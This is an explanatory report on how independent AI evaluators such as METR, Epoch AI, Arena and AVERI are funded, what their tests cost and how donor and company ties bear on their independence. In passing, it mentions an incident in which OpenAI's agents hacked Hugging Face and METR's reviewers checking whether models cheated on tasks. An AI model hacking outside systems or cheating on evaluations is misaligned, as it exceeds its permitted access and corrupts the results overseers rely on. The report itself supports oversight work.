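# Paying for public AI testing: donations, free model access and the independence of evaluators

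## What public AI testing is and who pays for it

In public AI testing, organisations measure what AI models can do and what harm they might cause, and publish results that anyone can read for free. This requires staff, test tasks, software, computing power and access to the models, as well as the funding and agreements that keep these available. Together, these make up evaluation infrastructure. An evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims.

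METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known non-profits doing public AI testing. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its website has a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both are free to read. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and companies bill by them, so free tokens amount to free use of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens,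 and METR has worked with all five on pilot risk assessments.

METR takes no money from the companies it examines, but it still relies on them for free tokens and access to unreleased models. If a company stopped giving it tokens, METR would have to pay for them. If the company withdrew access to its unreleased models, METR could not buy that access anywhere else.

### The kinds of platform

METR is one of a group of organisations that assess risk. They judge a model, a company's safeguards or an incident, usually in a report. METR's *Why donate?* lists a pilot study of the AI agents used inside frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It also lists a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Transluce, another non-profit, investigates incidents and evaluates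 models too. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it also builds tools for overseeing AI and makes them widely available to companies, governments, other non-profits and the public.

Other organisations make test sets, which are collections of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers that anyone can use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also runs its own evaluations of new models and hosts databases on AI chips, data centres and the computing power used in training. In *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI commits to publishing all its research by default. The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, and verifies the scores of the models it selects.

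A public leaderboard needs no expert to write the questions. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Only then do the models' names appear. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each model *i* a strength β<sub>i</sub> and takes the chance that voters prefer *i* to *j* to be

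e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>β<sub>j</sub></sup>).

Two equally strong models should each win half of their contests against each other. The published ranking uses the strengths that best fit the votes, excluding votes from visitors who already knew which models were answering. Visitors give Arena their votes and conversations and get free use of leading models, including unreleased ones that companies enter under codenames. Arena publishes some of this data for researchers and shares some with model companies, after removing details that would identify users.

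Shared testing software is less visible to the public, but it saves each evaluator from building everything from scratch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released evaluation tools, including an Engineering Playbook. LMSYS, a non-profit that grew out of a collaboration between several universities, develops open models, datasets and evaluation tools. Chatbot Arena began as one of its projects.

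Free testing does not always lead to public results. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran a safety test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without compensation. The method hid the questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google received a confidential report, while the public received a description of the method but no score.

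### Where the money comes from

Five sources of income support this work, and most evaluators combine several. Epoch AI's *Funders* covers two of them: the grants and donations it has received, and its engagements with AI companies, governments and investment firms. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) gives the fullest account of Arena's finances.

| Source of income | A current example | What the payer gets |
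|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 | The same free publications as everyone else; the grant is for general support and buys no particular project |
| In-kind support (goods or services instead of money) | AI companies give METR model access and free tokens | No product for sale; METR spends the tokens on evaluations, research and engineering, some of it concerning the givers' own models |
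| Payment by tested companies | Google DeepMind engaged Epoch AI in 2026 to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | Results for its own system on a well-known test |
| Sales and investment | Arena's sales reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, and investors have put in $250 million, as The Next Web reported | Customers get detailed analysis of how users rate models; investors get a stake in the company |
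| Government money | The European AI Office has a technical assistance contract with METR | Advice on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI |

The $22.7 million donation is unrestricted, so the recipient may spend it on any of its work. Three months earlier, the same funder had given Epoch AI $600,000 for computing power alone. Epoch AI also does commissioned work, for which it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do so that its donors do not end up subsidising its clients. It puts any profit from this work into its public research.

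The categories in the table also overlap. Arena's customers include companies on its leaderboard, so some of its sales income comes from companies it tests. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories whose models it tests, and states that the money does not influence its testing or its verification of scores. Computing firms have their own interests too. NVIDIA, AMD and Google Cloud are among the donors to LMSYS, which welcomes chips and cloud credits as well as cash. To judge a platform's income, a reader needs to know what form the support takes and whether the giver has a stake in the results.

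### Why the work has depended on voluntary support

Most people who benefit from a public test never pay for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a good test set as a public good in the economist's sense. Once it becomes a common standard, one group's use of it does not limit another's, and its maker cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. The maker alone pays for the experts, the checking and the computing. Regulators use the results to judge safety, businesses use them to choose products, and researchers build on them.

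Their model puts this into symbols. Let *B* be the validity of a test, meaning how well it tells strong models apart, let *V(B)* be its value to society, and let *I* be the investment that maintains it, at a cost *C(I)*. From society's point of view, investment should continue until the last unit adds as much value as it costs:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

A private maker captures only a share α of the value, somewhere between zero and one, and so stops when

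α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Because α is less than one, the maker stops too early. Suppose another $1 million of work on a test would be worth a total of $3 million to the people who rely on it, and the maker could recover a fifth of that, or $600,000. The work is worth doing, but the maker would lose $400,000 by doing it. Someone with a reason other than profit has to cover that loss.

The cost of a test also recurs, because makers must keep replacing old questions with harder ones, which fewer experts can write. A question that every leading model answers correctly no longer shows which is better, and one that has leaked into training data measures memory. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of a valid test rises as models improve, while the maker still gets only part of the benefit.

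The argument establishes the direction of the shortfall but not its size, which depends on α, and α depends on what the maker chooses to give away. Arena has found a way to raise α by keeping its ranking free and selling detailed analysis, which it can withhold. When Arena launched the paid service, LMArena's *New Product* promised that the leaderboard would remain free and that the same method would apply to every released model regardless of commercial interest. Epoch AI does something similar on a smaller scale. Its *What is Epoch* describes its data work as both a public good and a paid service, with brief private reports for clients. This approach suits evaluators whose data has buyers, but an investigation into whether a company's agents have escaped its control has great public value and no obvious customer apart from that company.

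The companies could pay, but most have had no legal duty to fund outside tests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) described the US federal process as voluntary. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those audits will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), which is a narrower task than testing models for the public.

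Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support "unpredictable and insufficient" and argues for a common fund that the companies would pay into. Even a well-funded evaluator needs a company's goodwill, because only the company that owns an unreleased model can give outsiders access to it.

### What independence requires

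Evaluators commonly present their independence as a matter of whose money they take. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a wider test with three conditions, all of them necessary:

- **Freedom of judgement.** Evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developers or from whoever supplies the infrastructure.
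- **Capability.** They can run the tests and repeat them.
- **Continuity.** Their institution can keep up the assessment over time, as new models replace old ones.

An evaluator can meet one of these and fail another. Masakhane, an African research community, led the design of Uhura, a test set made by translating English-language tests into African languages. The team ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues found no established terms for renewing those credits, so the team could design a test and publish its results but had no assurance of being able to repeat the test on the next generation of models. Its freedom of judgement is also open to some question, because several co-authors had ties to a model provider. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, has a permanent evaluation team and a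 mandate of several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power.

By the same standard, METR's refusal of company money protects its freedom of judgement but does much less to protect its capability, which depends partly on free tokens from the companies. Its continuity depends on donors and on the companies continuing to cooperate.

That dependence can lead to capture, the gradual shift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees or those who fund it, which can happen without a bribe or an order. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the need for strong working relationships with companies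 shaped the design of the pilot, including the offer of a "silent exit option" to participants. This disclosure, which METR made unprompted, is evidence of influence over the procedure but does not show that METR softened a finding.

Companies can also capture test sets by influencing their design. Esposito and Zhang argue that when scores affect sales, reputation or regulation, a company gains by steering a test towards its own strengths, and the gain grows with the stakes. The company can do this without falsifying any scores, by influencing which skills the test includes, which failures it leaves out and when its makers retire it.

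A conflict of interest is easier to identify. It is a financial or personal tie that could sway an evaluator's judgement or reasonably appear to. Appearances matter because outsiders can see an evaluator's ties but not whether they affected its judgement. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Neither company gave it money directly, but a reader of a Transluce report on Anthropic would still want to know the figure. In a case involving a personal tie, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation had ended.

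Evaluators handle financial conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and recusal (keeping people with a conflict out of the evaluation). Transluce, for instance, bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in that developer. Some ties are too large for disclosure or recusal to resolve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for organisations that work inside frontier AI companies as evaluators. The companies would neither own nor govern these organisations, which would do no other significant business with the companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

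Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. Critics have singled out people at METR for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in the dangers of AI. Financial accounts do not show people's beliefs, and recusing everyone who holds a particular outlook could leave a small field without specialists. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and calls for research into when and how they influence evaluators.

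## Working out what a free testing platform costs to run

An evaluator that runs out of money cannot repeat its tests on the next model, however carefully it has handled its conflicts of interest. Anyone financing one needs to separate the cost of building a test from the costs that return with every model and those that continue all year. A simple budget puts them together:

yearly cost = S + 12K / L + N × m

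S stands for the standing costs, mostly staff, hosting and security. K is the cost of building the test, and L is the number of months it stays useful. N is the number of models the evaluator tests in a year, and m is the cost of testing one of them. A test has to be replaced once every leading model passes it, so the term 12K / L converts the cost of building it into a yearly cost.

### Writing tasks and timing people on them

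A task for an AI agent usually consists of instructions, a computer environment and a way of scoring the result. Experts write these parts and check that the task can be solved. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher. An outsider's forum estimate from early 2025 put the cost of building FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, at $400,000 to $2 million. That estimate is rough because it relies on the pay offered in job advertisements and on guesses about how many mathematicians worked full-time.

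Tasks also need upkeep. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 when it revised its main set in January 2026. The number of long tasks, which take a person eight hours or more, rose from 14 to 31.

Many evaluators also pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, because a model's score alone does not show how hard the tasks were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 10, 20 and 40 hours would give 20 hours. Failed attempts also take up working time, but METR leaves them out of the average.

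This work can cost more than writing the questions. The METR researcher estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. That is more than $300 an hour, twice the $150 METR used for programmers' time in another study. The researcher's post does not break the figure down, but recruitment, checking and failed attempts could push the cost above the hourly wage.

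An evaluator can save money by using fewer people per task, but its results will be somewhat less accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated speed of AI progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the estimates for individual models by 28–47%. A platform that only tracks the trend can therefore manage with few human attempts, while one that must judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold has more reason to pay for extra ones.

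### Running the tests on each model

The cost of testing a model depends on the test, the model's token price, the number of tokens it uses and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Researchers at Princeton recorded all of these in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). Nine models made 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine tests, at a total cost of about $40,000. The average was less than $2 per attempt, but costs varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total for a later, larger set of 242 test runs at about $46,000, with a single run on GAIA, a test of general assistants, costing up to $2,829.

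Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines about ten tests into an Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. At least one other published figure for Fable 5 is lower, so $9,940 is best read as an order of magnitude. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions within the index, cost about $2,200 by itself, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called the highest for any model it had evaluated. The table adds figures from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article comparing the costs of many tests.

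| What the evaluator runs | Date of figure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $2,200 |
| GAIA, one agent, most expensive set-up | March 2026 | $2,829 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | $4,970 |
| PaperBench (reproducing 20 research papers), one agent | April 2026 | $9,500 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $9,940 |
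| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine tests, once each | October 2025 | $40,000 |
| The same, eight times each | April 2026 (estimate) | $320,000 |

The last row matters because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight runs. An evaluator that runs each task once saves most of the money but cannot tell whether an agent is reliable or was lucky. The Princeton team has paused its testing of new models to work on this problem.

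Spending more does not always give a better measurement. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Cost also depends on how much the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and the highest uses 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a score of 66 at the highest setting, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the second-highest, for $2.72. The cheaper setting is probably good enough for a public ranking, but an evaluator trying to establish the most a model can do has to pay for the highest.

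Very long tasks can cost far more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in a 2026 study, METR gave each of six models a budget of up to $10,000 for the same task, speeding up the training of a small language model. At that limit, one attempt by each model would cost $60,000.

Testing a model also takes staff time. METR connects the model to its software, tries it on a small practice set, and then runs it six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need fixing. Reviewers then check whether the model cheated. The process usually takes one to two weeks. In the spring of 2026, METR had no published result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it skips some models partly because its capacity is limited.

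### Engineering and hosting

An agent usually needs a separate virtual computer for each attempt at a task, and someone has to keep hundreds of these running at once. The Princeton team's shared software cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. METR has released its platform, Hawk, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). A new evaluator can therefore avoid much of the initial programming, though it still needs engineers to adapt and repair the software. On two of the Princeton leaderboard's tests, faults in the computer environment affected about 40% of runs.

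Some tests require specialised chips as well as tokens. In OpenAI's MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and get 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. Hugging Face estimates that one attempt at all 75 costs about $5,500, including $2,700 for processor time. A public leaderboard also costs money to host, and that cost grows with its audience.

### Security for confidential access

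A platform that tests only public models can operate with fairly ordinary security, but one with access to unreleased models or company secrets needs much more and has to maintain it between evaluations. METR described its own security measures in February 2026. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename. METR uses a separate secret copy of its software for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions without revealing anything, and METR commissions security tests and audits at least once a year.

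Two incidents soon led METR to spend more. In March 2026, attackers found a researcher's badly protected server and stole a key, a code that gave them access to an AI developer's models. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000 (METR, 2026). The developer had given METR these credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and staff were used to very heavy use. In May, another group probed METR's systems, apparently looking for access to frontier models, and METR temporarily shut down nearly all its public services.

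METR found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information, but it still hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from outside consultants. For a small organisation, two specialists and a consultancy contract are a large cost that stays the same however many models the organisation tests.

### Staff whom AI companies also want to hire

METR's researchers have to judge AI companies' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies train the models. People who can do this could also work for the companies. In an appeal to donors, METR wrote that it must "compete with labs directly for talent" and that recruitment was its main constraint on producing more and better research. It said fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, because pay at AI companies was rising fast.

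An organisation asking for donations has a reason to stress this hiring problem, and METR's later progress report shows that it can be overcome. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. It credited both its donors and strong interest from candidates. Budgeted salaries therefore have to follow the AI companies' pay to some extent, even if the work attracts people willing to earn less.

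That progress report gives no spending total. A US charity's total expenses can usually be found in its annual tax return, Form 990, which also shows the pay of its highest-paid staff. These returns can appear almost a year after the period they cover. They also leave out the value of donated services, so if an evaluator gets its tokens for free, its reported expenses can understate the cost of replacing it. More generally, Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year.

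### An illustrative budget

Suppose a platform has 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 20 hours, and it pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each one. This human comparison costs 100 × 20 × 3 × $100 = $600,000. Running a model five times on every task at $50 a run costs $25,000, so testing twelve models a year costs $300,000. Suppose the platform also employs ten staff, who cost $250,000 each, including taxes, equipment and office space. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of writing the tasks.

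The table shows the effect of longer tasks, assuming that the cost of a model run rises in proportion to task length and everything else stays the same.

| Length of each task | Human comparison | Twelve models | Ten staff | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $600,000 | $300,000 | $2.5 million | $3.4 million |
| 40 hours | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $2.5 million | $4.3 million |
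| 200 hours | $6 million | $3 million | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

With 20-hour tasks, staff account for about three-quarters of the total, and free tokens could save at most $300,000. With 200-hour tasks, the human comparison costs more than twice as much as the staff. The $100 hourly rate is low. At the roughly $300 implied by the METR researcher's estimate, the comparison would cost $1.8 million even for 20-hour tasks.

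### Why tasks keep getting longer

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The model itself may finish much faster. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

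p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>),

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 10-hour horizon has a two-thirds chance on a 5-hour task and a one-third chance on a 20-hour task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's largely software tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10). To keep its tasks equally far beyond the best models, an evaluator would have to move from the first row of the budget table to the last within a year.

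The best models would complete more than half of the 20-hour tasks in the example, so those tasks are already too short to find these models' limits. A platform that compares cheaper models could still use the tasks and would avoid much of the increase.

### Whether AI help and cheaper tokens offset the rise

METR has asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff have judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do better at supporting work, and METR uses them to flag possible cheating for human reviewers. In the study of language-model training, METR estimated human effort by interviewing two contributors and, separately, by asking a model. Both methods gave about 16 hours for every 1% gain in speed. Model estimates could replace some of the paid human attempts if they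 proved reliable, but METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain.

Falling token prices help evaluators less than they appear to. Cottier found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, which benefits people who use established abilities. Evaluators, however, have to test the newest models, which tend to use more tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that in 2025 Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, or over $400 each, and $2,400 testing more than 80 models that did not reason at length, or $30 or less each.

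The same pattern continued in 2026. In July, six weeks after Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 matched it at a 26% lower cost per task. In September, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, even though Anthropic had cut the price of re-reading stored text by 75%. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of human comparison, the largest item in the last row of the budget table.

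An evaluator can save money by using fewer tasks. For tests with fixed questions, researchers have cut computing costs by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, costs fall only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face. The method keeps tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved, because very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish models. Sharing full records of test runs would also save money, because companies, universities and auditors now often pay for overlapping runs of the same tests.

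### How quickly tests wear out

When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported. METR's tasks approached saturation faster. The set it expanded in January 2026 was already nearly saturated when METR wrote its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

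Dividing the cost of building a benchmark by its lifespan gives a yearly cost. If a successor to FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million, the forum estimate for FrontierMath itself, and lasted 14 months, replacing it would cost about $340,000 to $1.7 million a year. This range is only rough because it combines a guess about the cost of all of FrontierMath with the lifespan of its hardest tier. For METR-style tasks, $1 million spent on human comparison comes to $1 million a year if the tasks last twelve months and $2 million a year if they last six.

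Making tasks harder keeps them useful for longer, but at a rising cost. The figures below use the illustrative prices above, with 100 tasks and three people per task. They assume that the best models have a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and that a test stays useful until the horizon reaches the length of its tasks.

| Length of each task | Human comparison | Useful life | Cost per year of use |
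|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | $1.62 million | 3.6 months | $5.4 million |
| 108 hours | $3.24 million | 7.2 months | $5.4 million |
| 216 hours | $6.48 million | 10.8 months | $7.2 million |

Each doubling of task length doubles the cost but adds only 3.6 months of use. Beyond about 108 hours, longer tasks therefore cost more for each month of use. Time spent building the test also shortens the period of use. If the 54-hour tasks took four months to prepare, they would be out of date before the test opened. Using a set of 30 tasks would cut the yearly cost for the shorter two lengths to $1.6 million but make the results less precise.

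When an evaluator replaces a test, it also has to pay to run older models on the new version to keep its ranking comparable. Artificial Analysis changed all nine tests in version 4.1.1 of its index by version 5.0.2, which was in use by November 2026. It revised or narrowed four and replaced the other five with new tests. Even a smaller revision can shift the scale. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index in June 2026 and 60 in July, after Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests. At $5,000 to $10,000 per model, rerunning ten leading models would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

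Tasks that require judgement may remain useful tests for longer, since models have improved less at them than at coding. But a computer cannot score them automatically, so experts have to read every model's answers, and their work becomes a cost of each evaluation instead of a one-time cost of building the test. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the cost of human comparison, and several models can attempt a new batch at the same time. Each problem can be used only once, though, because a published solution can end up in the training data of later models.

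## Raising grants and donations, and depending on a few donors

Evaluators have to replace and rerun their tests every year, but donors usually promise money for a fixed period or a single project. This work can rely heavily on gifts. In 2024, METR received $13.6 million, 99.7% of it in contributions, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces figures from METR's tax return. About half of the spending went on pay.

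### How donations reach an evaluator

METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through The Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that brings large donors together to fund selected projects. On 9 October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but the announcement does not break down Canary's funding by donor. The $17 million is more than METR's total income for 2024, so METR must have recorded at least $3.4 million of it in other years.

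Donors of this size expect a plan. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a goal that by 2027 any new AI system can go through rigorous safety testing before its release. METR and RAND committed to developing test methods, running tests for dangerous capabilities and sharing their findings with policymakers. These commitments cover the subject and amount of work, but not what the tests should find.

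Many wealthy donors let advisers choose the recipients. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has no staff. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that the couple work with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One adviser's opinion can therefore direct a lot of money. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant record, shows that in September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for RAND's part of Canary, on the recommendation of Trevor Levin, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team.

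The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommends grants for donors to make. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $120,000 for METR from the investor Jaan Tallinn in the fund's 2025 round, plus $428,000 in matching pledges. A matching pledge is a promise to add to what other donors give, so an evaluator should not count it as income until those donors have paid.

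In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a separate body chooses who receives it. METR has received money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Donors to a pooled fund do not have to compare evaluators themselves, but their identities are harder to see, because METR's list of supporters includes the fund's name and not the names of the people who paid into it.

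METR receives small gifts through Every.org, a donation website. METR says the site passes them on in batches as unrestricted donations. On Every.org's *METR* page, one donor wrote that they gave because "I want a safer future for my kids and all of humanity." A person who gives $100 has no leverage over an evaluator, but it would take 48,000 such gifts a year to replace one donor who gives $4.8 million.

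### Restricted and unrestricted money

A restricted grant pays only for the purpose named in it. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks", and one of the resulting grants gave Princeton University $863,143 to test how well AI can do AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. The funder chose the general subject, and the researchers then proposed a test within it.

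At the other extreme, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million in 2024 to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. RAND could redirect the money as its priorities changed, but one person decided how to use it.

Restricted grants are better suited to building a test than to keeping it running. In the budget formula above, such a grant can cover K, the cost of building the test, but the standing costs S and the cost of testing new models, N × m, continue after the project ends. An evaluator with several project grants and little unrestricted money can therefore end up building new tests without the staff to run its old ones. Before accepting a project grant, it should ask whether the budget may include a share of security, management and engineering costs, and who will pay for reruns.

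### METR's donors and AVERI's

METR's website lists supporters including The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Individual donors include Dylan Field, Steve Newman and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The UK's AI Security Institute is also on the list, so METR accepts government money as well as private gifts. METR's 2024 tax return shows no income from services, so its small contract with the European AI Office cannot be identified in that year's figures.

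The list gives names but not amounts, which a reader has to find in tax records. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page by a company that sells data on charities, lists three grants to METR in 2024, from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest was just over $4.5 million, a third of METR's income that year, but the page does not show which funder gave it.

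Without that grant, METR would still have received about $9.1 million in 2024, enough to cover its $8.2 million of spending. But 2024 may have been an unusual year. According to Giving What We Can, METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, so some of the centre's grant may have been money raised earlier for the same team. METR has also hired more people since 2024.

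AVERI, the non-profit that tested Google's Gemini model in August 2026, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million when it launched that January (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The $13 million would pay for 14 staff for two years, which comes to $6.5 million a year, or about $464,000 per employee with all other costs included. At that rate, the $7.5 million would have lasted about 14 months.

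AVERI's supporters include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and Ralston, who also gives to METR. Unlike METR, AVERI has taken donations from current as well as former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check. It stands to gain commercially if AVERI helps make audits common, but it has no obvious reason to want lenient ones.

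### How long reserves last when a donor leaves

Runway is how long an organisation can operate on its reserves and expected income. If *R* is the reserves, *E* yearly spending and *I* yearly income, the runway in months is

12 × R / (E − I),

as long as spending exceeds income. Suppose an evaluator spends and receives $12 million a year and has $6 million in reserve. A donor who provides 40% of the income then leaves. Income falls to $7.2 million, the gap is $4.8 million a year, and the reserves last 12 × 6 / 4.8 = 15 months.

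The table repeats the calculation for other donors. In its last column, $2 million of the reserves is restricted to one project.

| Share of income lost | Gap per year | Runway | Runway with $2 million restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.2 million | 60 months | 40 months |
| 20% | $2.4 million | 30 months | 20 months |
| 40% | $4.8 million | 15 months | 10 months |
| 60% | $7.2 million | 10 months | 7 months |
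| 100% | $12 million | 6 months | 4 months |

METR had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024. If all its income had stopped and it had been free to spend all its net assets, they would have lasted just under eight months at that year's rate of spending.

If the evaluator in the example cuts its spending by 20% as soon as the 40% donor leaves, the gap halves and the reserves last 30 months. If it waits six months to make the cut, hoping to find a replacement donor, it uses up $2.4 million of its reserves first, and they last only 24 months in total. But a 20% cut at an organisation that spends half its money on pay probably means losing staff, who may be hard to hire back.

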